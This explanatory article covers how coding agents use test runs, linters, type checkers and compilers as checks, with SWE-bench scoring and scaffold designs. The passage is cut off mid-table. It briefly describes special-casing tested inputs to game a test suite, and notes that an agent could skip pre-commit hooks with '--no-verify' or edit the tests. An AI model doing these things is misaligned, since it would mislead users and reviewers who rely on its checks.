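# How coding agents use test execution to check their work

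## What it means for a coding agent to check its own work

A coding agent is a language model that completes a task over many steps by reading and editing a code repository (a software project's files and their recorded changes) and running commands in it. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. When a user asks for a bug fix or a new feature, the agent produces a patch, which is a set of added and removed lines. Along the way, it usually runs the project's tests, reads the output, and edits again if something failed. Programmers have worked this way for decades, but with an agent, no person has to look at the output between edits, so a mistake that the tests miss can easily reach the user.

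### The model and the scaffold

The model alone only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), runs the model's commands, returns the output and limits what the model may do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a shell command. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces its final message.

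A test result reaches the model as more text in its prompt. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* give an example. The model requests `pytest -q` (pytest is a common program for running Python tests), the scaffold confirms that its policy allows the command, the operating system runs it, and the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" comes back.

A scaffold can be very small. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one that offered two tools, a shell and a file editor. But the scaffold's design affects how well an agent performs. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised an agent's score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. With the old scaffold, the agent tended to write a solution, reread it, and stop. The new scaffold made it run a verification step before stopping.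 LangChain made several other changes at the same time, so the whole gain can't be attributed to that step, although the slides list it as the largest contributor.

### Tests, linters, type checkers and exit codes

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one small part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's test suite is its collection of unit tests, often together with larger tests that exercise several parts at once. A linter scans source code without running it and reports suspicious or untidy code, such as an unused variable. A type checker also works without running the program, and looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a number is required.

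All of these are commands, and every command returns a small integer, called the exit code, when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure, so a simple script can act on the result without parsing the printed output.

A check is any command whose result someone takes as evidence about the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) lists test harnesses, linters and type checkers among the commands that Codex can run. Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code is broader and includes any signal the model can read, even a browser screenshot compared with a design. One request often leads to several checks. In an example from the UT Austin slides, the user asks for a fix to the handling of empty queries, and the agent runs a narrow set of tests, a linter, a type checker and finally the full test suite.

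### One bug, three test runs

Suppose an online shop lists ten products to a page, and customers complain that the last page is missing. The code responsible is this:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so 25 products give two pages and the last five products vanish. The developer adds a test, `assert page_count(25, 10) == 3`, which brings the suite to twelve, and asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent runs the suite:

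```
FAILED test_partial_last_page - assert 2 == 3
1 failed, 11 passed        (exit code 1)
```

The output contains the name of the failing test, the value the function returned and the value the test expected. The agent changes the line to `items // per_page + 1` and runs the suite again:

```
FAILED test_full_pages - assert 3 == 2
1 failed, 11 passed        (exit code 1)
```

The count and the exit code are the same as before, but the new test now passes and an older test, with 20 products, fails because the edit has added an empty third page. Only the text of the failure shows this. The agent replaces the line with `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, which rounds up. The third run ends with twelve passes and exit code 0, and the agent reports that it has finished.

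The final run shows only that the tested calls returned the expected values. A function that returned 3 whenever `items` equalled 25, and otherwise divided as before, would have passed the same twelve tests. Code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers only for them is called special-casing. It is one way of gaming a check, which means making the check pass without doing what the user asked. Honest mistakes can also pass. Any wrong patch that a check accepts is a false pass, whatever the reason, and a correct patch that a check rejects is a false failure.

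### Checks, rewards and judges

In the page-count example, the test suite served as an inference-time verifier, a check that runs while the agent is working on a user's task ("inference" means running a trained model). The suite's output entered the prompt and influenced the agent's next edit. Nothing computed a score, and the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, did not change.

Developers also use tests in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. The program runs the tests on the finished attempt, turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works even if the model never sees the test output, and the effect persists in every later session.

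The same test suite can give a coding agent feedback and determine its reward during training. The agent may run the suite, read a failure, repair the code and submit, after which the training program runs the suite again to compute the reward. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model in the first release of Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it could "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result". Training may therefore be why an agent keeps working when a test fails, even though it receives no reward while working for a user. It is less safe to infer from an agent's training what it can check in use. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that a model that benefited from reference answers in training does not have those answers when it meets a new task.

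A test result depends on what the code did when it ran, whereas a model acting as judge reads the patch and gives an opinion on it, possibly without running any code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the two kinds of grader. Tests and linters are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid solution that takes an unexpected form. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but they cost more, and their verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human ones. That comparison concerns evaluation, but a judge can also check work while the agent is still on the task. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a service in which a separate grader agent compares the outcome with a written rubric and sends failures back for rework.

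### Three uses of a test result

Liang and colleagues organise their survey of 87 records by which decision a test changes. For an agent at work, the three decisions that matter most are what to edit next, whether to stop, and which of several patches to keep.

When an agent uses a test result to guide its next edit, the result is useful for its details. A bare failure shows only that something is wrong. An assertion message adds the observed and expected values, and a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the error occurred) points to a place in the code. Liang and colleagues caution that richer output can also be longer and noisier, so it is not necessarily better. In the page-count example, an agent that saw only exit codes could not have known that its first edit had accomplished anything.

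A test result can also act as a stop rule, which decides when the agent may end its work. The rule may also be the agent's own judgement, a script, a second model, a retry limit or a person. The basic Codex loop relies on the model's own output and ends when the model stops making tool calls. Anthropic observes that without a check to run, "looks done" is the only signal Claude has. An exit code is enough to decide whether to stop, but errors do more harm here. A false pass ends the work with the bug still in place, and a false failure can send the agent back to rewrite correct code.

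The remaining use of tests is as a filter. The agent or its scaffold produces several candidate patches for one task, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes. This idea is older than today's coding agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the original Codex model, approximated a programmer's trial and error by generating many samples and selecting one that passed all the unit tests. With 100 samples per problem, a version named Codex-S produced at least one correct function for 77.5% of the problems. Filtering doesn't improve any candidate, and if all 100 pass, the tests give no reason to prefer one over another. The 77.5% is best read as a ceiling, because it assumes selection with the same tests that define a correct answer, and a user with a new task rarely has those.

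### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, or from later benchmarks based on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

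Each task has two lists of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is applied, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and they check behaviour that the patch should not change. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`, and the FAIL_TO_PASS test checks that the same input yields `2*x/(x-1)`.

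To score a patch, the evaluation program restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. The task counts as resolved only if the log shows that every test on both lists passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch scores zero if it still does not apply after an automatic attempt to repair its format.

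There is no partial credit, so the first edit to `page_count` would score the same as an empty patch. It fixes the issue but breaks older behaviour, which Jimenez and colleagues call "breaking resolved". *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the same rule, counting partial fixes, regressions and missing patches all as unsuccessful.

The resolved rate is the share of tasks whose final patch passes these tests. In the 2023 paper, the best model, Claude 2, reached 1.96%, writing each patch from retrieved files without running anything. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score then because many of the remaining tests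 rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. A resolved rate is therefore safer for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks than for measuring an agent's skill in absolute terms.

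### Hidden tests and visible tests

An agent can run visible tests during the task, while hidden tests run only after it has submitted its patch. On SWE-bench, the agent normally receives the issue text and the old code, and the evaluators withhold the scoring tests. However, Epoch AI notes that some of these, the PASS_TO_PASS tests, come from the project's existing suite, so the agent can often find and run many of them in the repository. The agent does not have the tests for the issue itself.

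An agent on SWE-bench therefore has to produce its own evidence that the bug is gone. It often does this with an agent-written test, which is a test the agent writes during the task to examine or check its patch. Anthropic describes a run in which an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the reported bug, edited the source, reran the script, and submitted after 12 steps. The benchmark's tests ran only after the submission, and they passed.

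A deployed agent can usually run the developer's own test suite, which sits in the repository, and can also edit it unless something prevents this. Anthropic's training material for developers recommends putting the whole suite behind a single command such as `make test`. For bug fixes, it advises saving a failing test before the agent starts the repair and blocking changes to that test. Codex reads a file named AGENTS.md in which developers can list their test commands, and codex-1's standing instructions require it to run all the checks listed there after its last change. The patch then normally goes to a human reviewer and to the company's automated build, which often runs the same suite again. An ordinary repository may therefore have no separate set of automated tests, like the one on SWE-bench, that can expose a false pass in the agent's own checks.

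## How an agent runs a check and uses the output

In an ordinary repository, the agent's own checks may be the only automated ones run on a patch before a person reads it. The agent therefore needs to run the right command, on a machine where the project works, and see the part of the output that explains any failure. The obstacles are often mundane, such as a missing library or a database that isn't running.

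### Finding the right command

The model first has to learn how the project runs its tests. It can often work this out from the repository, because files such as `package.json`, `Makefile` or `Cargo.toml` contain the commands or at least show which tools the project uses. The user can also include the command in the request. Developers put instructions that apply to every session in a file, which the scaffold adds to the prompt before the model starts work.

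Codex can get its test commands from AGENTS.md files. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a personal file from the user's home directory. It then reads at most one instruction file from each directory between the top of the repository and the directory where the user started the session. It joins the files in that order, so the most specific one comes last and overrides the others. In OpenAI's example, the personal file has an instruction to run `npm test` after every change to JavaScript code, and a file in the payments directory replaces that command with `make test-payments`.

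This procedure can leave the agent with the wrong command. The walk ends at the starting directory, so a session that starts at the top of the repository doesn't load the payments file, even if the bug is in the payments code. Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, and it adds the files nearest the code last, so those are the first to be left out. The model may still find the omitted files while exploring the repository, but it isn't guaranteed to.

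Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md, though recent versions read AGENTS.md if a repository has no CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's glossary. A test command is safer in this file than in the chat, because Claude Code replaces a conversation with a summary when it approaches the limit of the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user only typed in the chat may be lost. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2026) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files that GitHub's agent reads, so one file can serve several products.

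The wording of an AGENTS.md file also matters. *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) examines the one in OpenAI's Codex repository, which ties each command to a kind of change. After a change to the terminal interface, the agent should run `cargo test -p codex-tui`, which tests only that package. After a change to the shared core packages, it should run the full suite, because an error there can break code elsewhere.

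Anthropic advises developers to put an example of healthy output next to each command, such as "Build succeeded", which must appear at the end of a build. This helps catch a run that succeeds without testing anything. For instance, `cargo test` with a filter that matches no test names reports zero passed tests and still exits with code 0.

### Preparing the environment

Tests need suitable versions of the project's libraries, and some also need a running database or a network service. An agent on a developer's machine can use whatever the developer has installed. A cloud agent starts on a clean machine that someone has to set up.

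OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex runs a cloud task. Codex creates a container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes), checks out the chosen branch and runs a setup script with internet access. It then applies the agent's internet access settings, which block access by default, and the model starts editing code and running checks. If the setup script missed a library, the agent can't download it unless the user has allowed access. Codex also removes stored secrets before the agent starts, so a test that needs one of them fails in the container even if it passes on a developer's laptop.

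Codex caches a prepared container for up to 12 hours to save time. It builds the container from the repository's default branch and switches to the task's branch later. If that branch needs newer libraries, the tests run against the old ones unless the user has supplied a maintenance script that updates them.

Claude Code's cloud sessions similarly run in a fresh Ubuntu virtual machine, which comes with pytest, common linters, PostgreSQL and Redis, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. PostgreSQL and Redis don't run until Claude starts them. Anthropic saves a snapshot of the prepared machine for later sessions, but the snapshot contains only files, so a database started by the setup script won't be running in those sessions. Every test that connects to it then fails, even if the code is correct. The machine has about 16 GB of memory and may stop tests that need much more.

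Other companies try to reduce the setup work. According to Google's *Environment setup*, the company's agent Jules examines the repository, looks for hints in `agents.md` or the readme, and accepts a script for complicated projects. Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, which many projects already use for automated builds. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains how a project can install its tools there in advance or switch to Windows.

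Posts on OpenAI's user forum describe what happens when setup fails. In *Codex cloud*, a user wanted a small lint fix, but the build failed because the setup script could not download its packages. The user put the failure rate at "probably 30% of the time", which is one person's impression, not a measurement. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, the agent could not finish the installation and said it would try the tests anyway. Another user found that the container had no .NET tools, so the agent could not compile the project.

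An agent in this position can still submit a patch, but it won't have run it. The error messages can also mislead the model. If it mistakes a missing library for a bug in the code, it may change imports that were correct. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* warns that "many quality issues are really setup issues" and recommends configuring the real environment early.

### Running the command

After the model requests a command, the scaffold controls where and for how long it runs. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that five run commands in Docker containers. Codex CLI, the version of Codex for a developer's own terminal, relies on the operating system to restrict access to files and the network. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run commands directly on the user's machine.

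Isolation protects the user from harmful commands, but it can also make tests fail when the code is correct. Codex's local sandbox usually limits the agent to the project's directory and blocks network access by default. A test that contacts a server or writes a temporary file outside that directory can fail because of these restrictions.

The scaffold also determines what carries over from one command to the next. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's tools, each command runs in a separate process and environment variables do not carry over. If the model activates a Python virtual environment (a project's private set of libraries) and then runs pytest as a separate command, the activation won't apply to pytest, which may report that the libraries are missing. Anthropic advises activating the environment before launching Claude Code. By contrast, the shell tool Anthropic provides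 for developers building their own scaffolds keeps one session open, so variables persist.

Slow test suites run into time limits. Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten under the standard settings. If the command still hasn't finished, Claude Code normally moves it to the background, and the model can continue with other work. In an unattended session, the command then gets another 30 minutes, or 10 in some scripted runs, before Claude Code stops it. Running the command in the background avoids wasting the work already done, but if the model edits files while the suite is running, the results may reflect code that has since changed, or a mixture of old and new code.

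Memory limits can be harder to diagnose. On Linux, a user can cap the memory available to Claude Code's commands. If a test run exceeds the cap, the operating system kills a command, and the model receives a result that shows a crash but doesn't mention the cap.

The model can also make the exit code misleading by how it writes the command. To shorten the test output, it might run `pytest | tail -20`, which prints only the last twenty lines. But a shell normally reports the exit code of the last program in a pipeline, which here is `tail`, and `tail` succeeds even if half the tests failed. A model that reads the printed summary will notice the failures, but a script that checks only the exit code will miss them.

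### Cutting the output to length

A failing test suite can print thousands of lines, so scaffolds limit how much output reaches the model. Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, and users can raise this limit to 150,000. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex limits each stored tool output to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

The part of long output that a scaffold removes affects what the agent can learn from a check. *Unified execution (#3288)*, a change to Codex's open-source code, added an experimental command runner that removed the middle of long output. Pytest prints its progress first, then the details of each failure, and finally a short summary, so removing the middle tends to keep the names of the failing tests and lose the stack traces. Keeping only the end would also preserve pytest's summary, but it would work badly with many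 compilers, whose first error often causes the later ones.

Truncating output does less harm if the full text is saved. A later Codex change, *Move exec command truncation into ExecCommandToolOutput (#14169)*, stores each command's raw output along with its exit code, running time and original length. Claude Code writes output to a file as the command runs. When a successful command prints too much, the model receives the file's location and a preview. When a command fails, the model receives an excerpt instead. In choosing between the two, Claude Code treats exit code 1 as a failure except for a few commands, such as `grep` and `diff`, that use it to report an ordinary result, such as finding no match.

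The model can usually recover a lost line by running the failing test on its own, though this takes another step. Developers can help by choosing a quieter test command, or by raising the limit if the full log regularly exceeds it.

### Adding the result to the context

In a simple scaffold, the shortened output stays in the prompt because every later call to the model sends the whole history again. A 12,000-token test log from step 10 of a 50-step task appears in 40 further prompts, which adds 480,000 tokens of input. Many model providers can avoid reprocessing text they have recently processed, so the cost rises less than proportionally, but the log still takes up room in the context window.

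Scaffolds therefore trim the history as well as individual outputs. Rombaut found seven strategies among the 13 scaffolds. SWE-agent, a research scaffold, can keep the first few and most recent outputs and drop those in between. OpenCode first replaces older tool outputs with short markers, keeping roughly the latest 40,000 tokens, and only then has a model write a summary. Prometheus, another research scaffold, keeps a separate message list for each stage of its work and clears selected lists before a retry. The smallest scaffold in the study, mini-swe-agent, does no trimming and crashes if the history outgrows the context window.

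Trimming can remove evidence that the agent later needs. In the page-count example, only the names of the failing tests showed that the first edit had changed anything. An agent that no longer has the first output can't compare those names without running the old code again. Gemini CLI addresses the general problem by prompting the model to check for lost critical information after each summary. Rombaut found no other scaffold that does this.

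### Choosing the next edit

With the test output in its prompt, the model picks its next action. It might open the file named in a stack trace, change a line, or rerun a single test with more detailed output. Most scaffolds have no rules for which action should follow which kind of failure, so the quality of the choice depends on how well the model interprets the output.

AutoCodeRover is an exception. If failing tests are available, this scaffold can use them to calculate where the fault probably lies before the model proposes a patch. It records which methods each test runs and gives every method a suspiciousness score, using a formula known as Ochiai:

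score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the method, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose one test fails. A method that only this test runs scores 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1. A utility method that this test and 24 passing tests all run scores 1 / √(1 × 25) = 0.2. AutoCodeRover gives the model the five highest-scoring methods as advice. No other scaffold in the study uses test results this way, although Rombaut cites work by Ceka and colleagues that found that locating the bug is the main bottleneck for agents.

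Misreading test output can waste time and resources. Rombaut cites Majgaonkar and colleagues, who found that failed runs of three agents were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, and Fan and colleagues, who found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. Neither figure isolates the time or resources spent on testing. Hard tasks probably take longer and fail more often whatever the agent does, and the agents in the first comparison used different models. Bouzenia and Pradel give a better idea of what happens in the extra steps. They found that failing agents tended to repeat the same cycles of action without adapting to the results.

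### Who decides when to test

Some scaffolds leave it to the model to run the tests and use the output, while others start the tests themselves. Rombaut's study covers 13 scaffolds, including terminal tools for developers, such as Aider and Gemini CLI, and systems designed mainly for SWE-bench, such as Prometheus and SWE-agent.

| Scaffold | What leads to a test run | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
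| SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, OpenCode | The model requests it | A general command tool |
| Moatless Tools | The model requests it | Dedicated validation tools |
| Prometheus | The scaffold moves to a verification step, where the model requests commands | A command runner only |
| Aider | The scaffold runs the user's test command after each edit, if the user has enabled this | No tools |
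| AutoCodeRover | The scaffold runs optional stages for reproducing and locating the bug | Search tools only |
| Agentless | The scaffold follows a fixed series of steps | No ability to run commands |

In eight of the 13, testing is one more shell command that the model may or may not run. The model can run one test after a small edit and the full suite at the end, and it can use any test program that has a command line. But it can also skip the tests. An instruction in CLAUDE.md to run tests before every commit is part of the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

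Moatless Tools is the only scaffold in Rombaut's study with dedicated tools for running tests or linters. A dedicated tool lets the scaffold recognise a test run and return the result in a fixed form, whereas a general shell tool runs `pytest` much as it runs `ls`. This might make results easier to use, but Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so we can't tell from the study whether dedicated tools lead to better patches.

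Aider does not leave the decision to run checks to the model. The user selects the files, the model writes its edits as text, and the scaffold applies them. According to Aider's *Linting and testing*, the scaffold then lints the edited files by default, and it also runs tests after each edit if the user has supplied a test command and turned on automatic testing. When a command returns a non-zero exit code, Aider sends the error output back to the model to fix. This can repeat without user input up to a fixed number of rounds, set by `max_reflections` in the code.

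With automatic testing on, Aider runs the user's exact test command after every edit, so the model can't skip the tests or choose a smaller set. If the command runs a full suite that takes ten minutes, every edit is followed by a ten-minute check. Aider treats a non-zero exit code as a failure, so a misleading code starts an unnecessary repair. Some code formatters, for example, return a non-zero code just because they have tidied a file. Aider's documentation suggests a small script that runs the formatter twice. The first run makes the changes, and the second returns zero unless a real problem remains.

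Prometheus lies between these designs. Its scaffold divides the work into steps and gives the model different tools in each one. The editing step has five file tools, and the step that verifies a bug fix has only `run_command`. The model therefore can't use the editing tools during verification, though it can still change files with shell commands. Prometheus uses a cheaper model to run tests and a stronger one for analysis and editing.

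Rombaut suggests that how a scaffold organises testing may matter more than a model's tendency to write tests. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. The study covers one version of each scaffold, and a single author classified them with help from language models, checking the results against the source code. A fair experiment would keep the model fixed and change only the rule for when tests run.

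### Codex, Claude Code and Devin

Codex and Claude Code both leave ordinary testing to the model. In OpenAI's account of a cloud task, the agent edits code, runs checks and tries to validate its work. According to the manual, Codex can handle this loop only if the prompt or AGENTS.md tells it what a good result looks like. Anthropic also describes tests as part of Claude's work on a task, and suggests requests such as "run pytest after each change" for users who want tests run at particular points. To guarantee that tests run, a developer has to add a hook, a command that the scaffold runs automatically at a set point.

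OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI and a reference version of the cloud container, so a developer can read how the scaffold runs a command or try the project's setup on another machine. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, which is why Rombaut left the tool out. Claude Code's documentation gives precise limits for time and output, but outsiders can't check them against the code.

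Cognition's Devin is also a closed product. Automation Switch, a site that reviews developer tools, lists it among the agents that read AGENTS.md, so Devin can presumably get a project's test commands from that file, as Codex does. The listing doesn't show how Devin's scaffold shortens test output, or whether the scaffold ever starts a test run without a request from the model.

### Failures that the patch did not cause

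A test may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's edit, even when the command is right and the machine is working. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code, often because it depends on timing, a network service or the order the tests run in. In a large suite, even rare random failures add up. For example, if each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in a full run is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Over ten full runs, the chance rises to about 63%. Failure rates in real suites vary widely.

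A person who knows the project may recognise a flaky test and ignore its failure, but an agent new to the repository has only the output to go on. It may treat the failure as its own mistake and rewrite correct code, and if the next run passes by chance, the rewrite will appear to have worked. Rerunning the failed test before editing anything is an easy way to guard against this. A pass on the rerun doesn't clear the patch, though, because the patch may have introduced a timing bug that appears only occasionally. If the test never failed at random before the patch but does afterwards, there is reason to suspect the patch.

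Some tests may already be failing before the agent edits any code. To identify them, the agent can run the suite once before its first edit and save the list of failures. After the patch, any failure not on that list is new. SWE-bench also compares test results from before and after a patch. For an agent, this comparison requires one extra run of the suite, which may take a few seconds or most of an hour.

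Aider's exit-code rule doesn't distinguish old failures from new ones. If an unrelated test was already broken, the suite returns a non-zero code after every edit, and the scaffold prompts the model for a repair each time until it reaches its limit. The model may recognise from the output that the failure is unrelated. Anthropic's sample CLAUDE.md can create a similar problem, since it requires `make test` to be "all green" before the agent reports a task complete. In a repository with one old failure, an agent that follows this instruction has to repair something the user never mentioned or leave the task unfinished. A more workable instruction for such a project would list the known failures and require that there be no new ones.

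## Linters, type checkers and compilers as checks

Linters, type checkers and compilers don't run the program, so they avoid many of the problems that tests have. They need no database, and they normally give the same result on the same code. They also check code that no test runs, such as an error handler for a full disk. But a clean result from them shows much less about what the program does than a passing test does.

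### What each check can establish

If an agent misspells `per_page` as `per_pgae` in a Python function, Python raises an error only when that line runs, but a linter reports the undefined name straight away. But most linters don't track types across files, so they would accept `page_count("25", 10)`, which passes text where the function needs a number.

A type checker would report that call if the function declared its types, as in `def page_count(items: int, per_page: int)`. The shop's version doesn't, so Python type checkers generally accept any argument to it. Even with the declarations, a type checker can't catch swapped arguments, as in `page_count(10, 25)`, because both are whole numbers.

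A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and stops if the code breaks the rules of the language. In Java, Rust and Go, those rules include types. If an agent renames a function and doesn't update one of its callers, the build fails and the error message gives the file and line. The original page-count bug would compile in all three languages, because dividing and rounding down is legal and nothing in the code specifies that the shop wanted to round up.

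Standard tools also don't include a project's own rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Many of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on database code importing web code. With their default settings, nine free tools, including the usual linters and compilers for each language, found 8 of the 31. Wynter's company sells a competing checker and chose the defects, so this isn't an estimate of how many bugs linters catch in general. It does suggest that passing a linter is weak evidence that a patch follows a project's conventions.

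### Rejecting a broken edit

The earliest a scaffold can run a static check is during the edit itself. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) built a linter into the scaffold's edit command. The model supplied a range of line numbers and the replacement text. If the linter found a serious error, such as broken indentation, the scaffold discarded the edit, showed the model the error and the surrounding code, and prompted it to try again.

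With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.0% without the linter, and 10.3% without the edit command, when the model had to change files with ordinary shell commands. The linter made a difference of nine tasks, which is a small number to base an estimate on.

Yang and colleagues also found that the model had trouble recovering from bad edits, which plausibly explains the gain. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Part of that drop is probably because edits that fail the first time tend to be harder. Still, discarding a broken edit lets the next attempt start from valid code.

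The benefit may be smaller now. Rombaut found that SWE-agent and several other scaffolds have adopted exact string replacement, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text. This removes errors from miscounted line numbers, and newer models probably write fewer syntax errors.

Automatically rejecting edits only works for errors that are unacceptable even temporarily. Renaming a function used in five files can leave the project failing its type check until the last file is updated. A scaffold that rejected every edit with a type error would block the rename at the first file.

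### Diagnostics after an edit

For type errors, the scaffold can keep the edit and report the problem. Code editors already do this for people by using a language server, a background program that keeps an analysis of the project in memory and updates it as files change. A full type check of a large project can take tens of seconds, according to CircleCI (2026), while a language server can report the errors from an edit within milliseconds. Claude Code users can install a language server as a plugin, such as Anthropic's *TypeScript LSP*.

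Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes how the company's Hermes Agent checks its edits. After an edit, Hermes parses the file to look for syntax errors. If there are none, it sends the new content to the language server and compares the errors the server reports with those from before the edit. The model receives only the new errors, with their line numbers, so that existing ones don't distract it. If the server takes more than about 80 milliseconds, Hermes adds the server's findings to a later tool result. If the model tries to finish while a check is still running, Hermes waits up to five seconds and sends the model any errors before accepting the answer.

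An empty error list doesn't always mean the code has no errors. If the language server is too slow, Hermes reports no data for that edit. If the server crashes, Hermes skips it for the rest of the session and falls back on the syntax check, which can return "ok" for a file with type errors. Some language servers also run code from the project. The one for Rust runs the project's build scripts, for example, so Hermes starts it only in directories the user has trusted.

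There can also be too many diagnostics, because changing one widely used type may cause hundreds of errors. The scaffold in *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks the diagnostics, removes duplicates, and limits the number from each file and overall.

There is little evidence on how much diagnostics help by themselves. In *SWE-Master* (2026), access to a language server raised MiniMax-M2.1's resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 68.4% to 70.4% and cut the average run from 82 turns to 77. But the model received a whole set of language-server tools, so we can't tell how much of this modest gain came from diagnostics.

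### Checks before a commit

A project can also run its linters and type checker when the agent commits its work. A Git pre-commit hook is a script that Git runs before recording a commit, and a non-zero exit code cancels the commit. The agent can then read the output and fix the code. The agent has usually finished all the related edits before it commits, so the hook can be stricter than a check that runs after every edit, like Aider's. Anyone with shell access, including an agent, can skip the hook with `git commit --no-verify`, so projects often repeat the same checks in the automated build.

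### Lint rules that explain the repair

Developers can write their own lint rules for conventions that standard linters don't cover. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write an entire product, about a million lines of code in five months. The team divided each part of the product into layers, such as data types, services and user interface, and specified which layers could depend on which. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, enforce these dependency rules, as well as rules for logging, naming and file size.

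The team wrote the error messages to include repair instructions, because a linter's output goes straight into the model's prompt. A rule of this kind might print:

```
billing/types.ts:4  Types must not import from Service.
Move InvoiceStatus into billing/types.ts and import it from there.
```

The same instruction could go in AGENTS.md, but it would then take up context in every session. Lopopolo reports that one large instruction file crowded out the task and soon went out of date. A lint message appears only when the agent breaks the rule, next to the line that broke it. Lopopolo gives no measurements of how much the messages helped.

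Wynter's experiment comes closer to measuring this. Claude Code worked on 25 defective pull requests with three models, five times per model in each condition. The agent either had to review the change and fix any problems by itself, or received findings from the commercial checker, each with a location and a repair goal but no patch. With the findings, the share of runs that fixed every defect, compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

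The gains came mainly from rules that the code didn't reveal. When the fault was visible in the code, the models already repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without the checker. The checker also helped on five pull requests that had no defect. It reported nothing, and agents that had it left the code unchanged, while agents without it usually made changes.

These results probably show the checker at its best, since it detected all 31 planted defects. The experiment is good evidence that accurate findings with locations are useful, but it doesn't show how much the wording matters, because Wynter didn't compare findings that stated a repair goal with findings that gave only a location.

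### Code that compiles and still fails

An agent that stops once its code compiles hasn't seen the program work. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, recorded how often six models also ran the program. Each model tried 15 times to build the same task-management server in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The scaffold logged every run of the TypeScript compiler in check-only mode and of a demo script that exercised the finished system.

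| Model | Compiler runs per trial | Compiler runs that passed | Trials in which the model ran the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 17% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 22% | 20% |
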